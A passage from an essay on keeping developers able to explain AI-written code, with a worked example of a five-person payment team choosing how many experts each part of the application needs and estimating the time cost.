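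In the raw results, the people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate, but not significantly more accurate than those who did no exercise. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than doing no exercise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either exercise helps people catch errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, nobody thought that working without the exercises best supported critical thinking, so an exercise can feel useful even if it doesn't improve results.

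For a team that uses AI explanations, the safest approach is probably for the developer to predict or explain something first, then check her answer against the running program. The agent can write the questions as long as it doesn't also supply the answers.

### A payment application with five developers

No team has time to apply all these practices to all its code. Suppose five developers maintain an application that takes payments for an online shop. They could decide how many people must be able to explain each part by asking how much harm a mistake in it would do before anyone noticed, and whether they could undo that harm.

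| Part | People who can explain it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charging cards and retrying failed charges | 2 | A mistake takes customers' money before anyone notices |
| Refunds | 2 | A wrong amount can look normal |
| Daily comparison with the bank's records | 2 | This is the main check on charges and refunds |
| Staff permissions | 2 | A mistake could let the wrong person send money |
| Receipt emails | 1 | Customers notice mistakes, and the team can send corrections |
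| Monthly sales report | 1 | The team can recalculate it from the payment records |
| Layout of the payment page | 0 | Anyone can see a fault, and the old layout is easy to restore |
| Generator of invented test data | 0 | It never touches real payments |

The parts in the last two rows still need tests and perhaps an AI reviewer, but nobody has to study their code. Any code on the payment page that handles card details belongs with charging.

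The table requires ten assignments, or two for each developer. The team can give the daily comparison to two people who handle neither charges nor refunds, so that one person's misunderstanding is less likely to affect both the payments and the check on them. Having a second expert also reduces the risk that departures leave a part with no expert. If each developer has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, and they leave independently, that risk is 20% with one expert and 4% with two.

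Amazon made a similar selection when it required two-person review of changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days, according to *Vibe Coding*. But two people can approve a change they can't explain, so each expert in the payment team should separately answer questions such as what the program does if the bank doesn't respond.

Results from the gate in Sankaranarayanan's experiment suggest that explaining AI-written code adds about a third to the time it takes to build. A team that required one developer to explain every change would spend this extra time on all its work. If the team required explanations only for the four critical parts, and a quarter of its work touched them, the extra time would fall to about 9%, or about 17% if both experts had to explain each change. The second expert may need longer because she did not direct the agent, while experienced developers may need less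 time than novices did.

The team would have to revise the table as the application changes. For example, if the company starts using the monthly sales report to file its taxes, an unnoticed mistake could reach the tax office, so the report should probably have a second expert.
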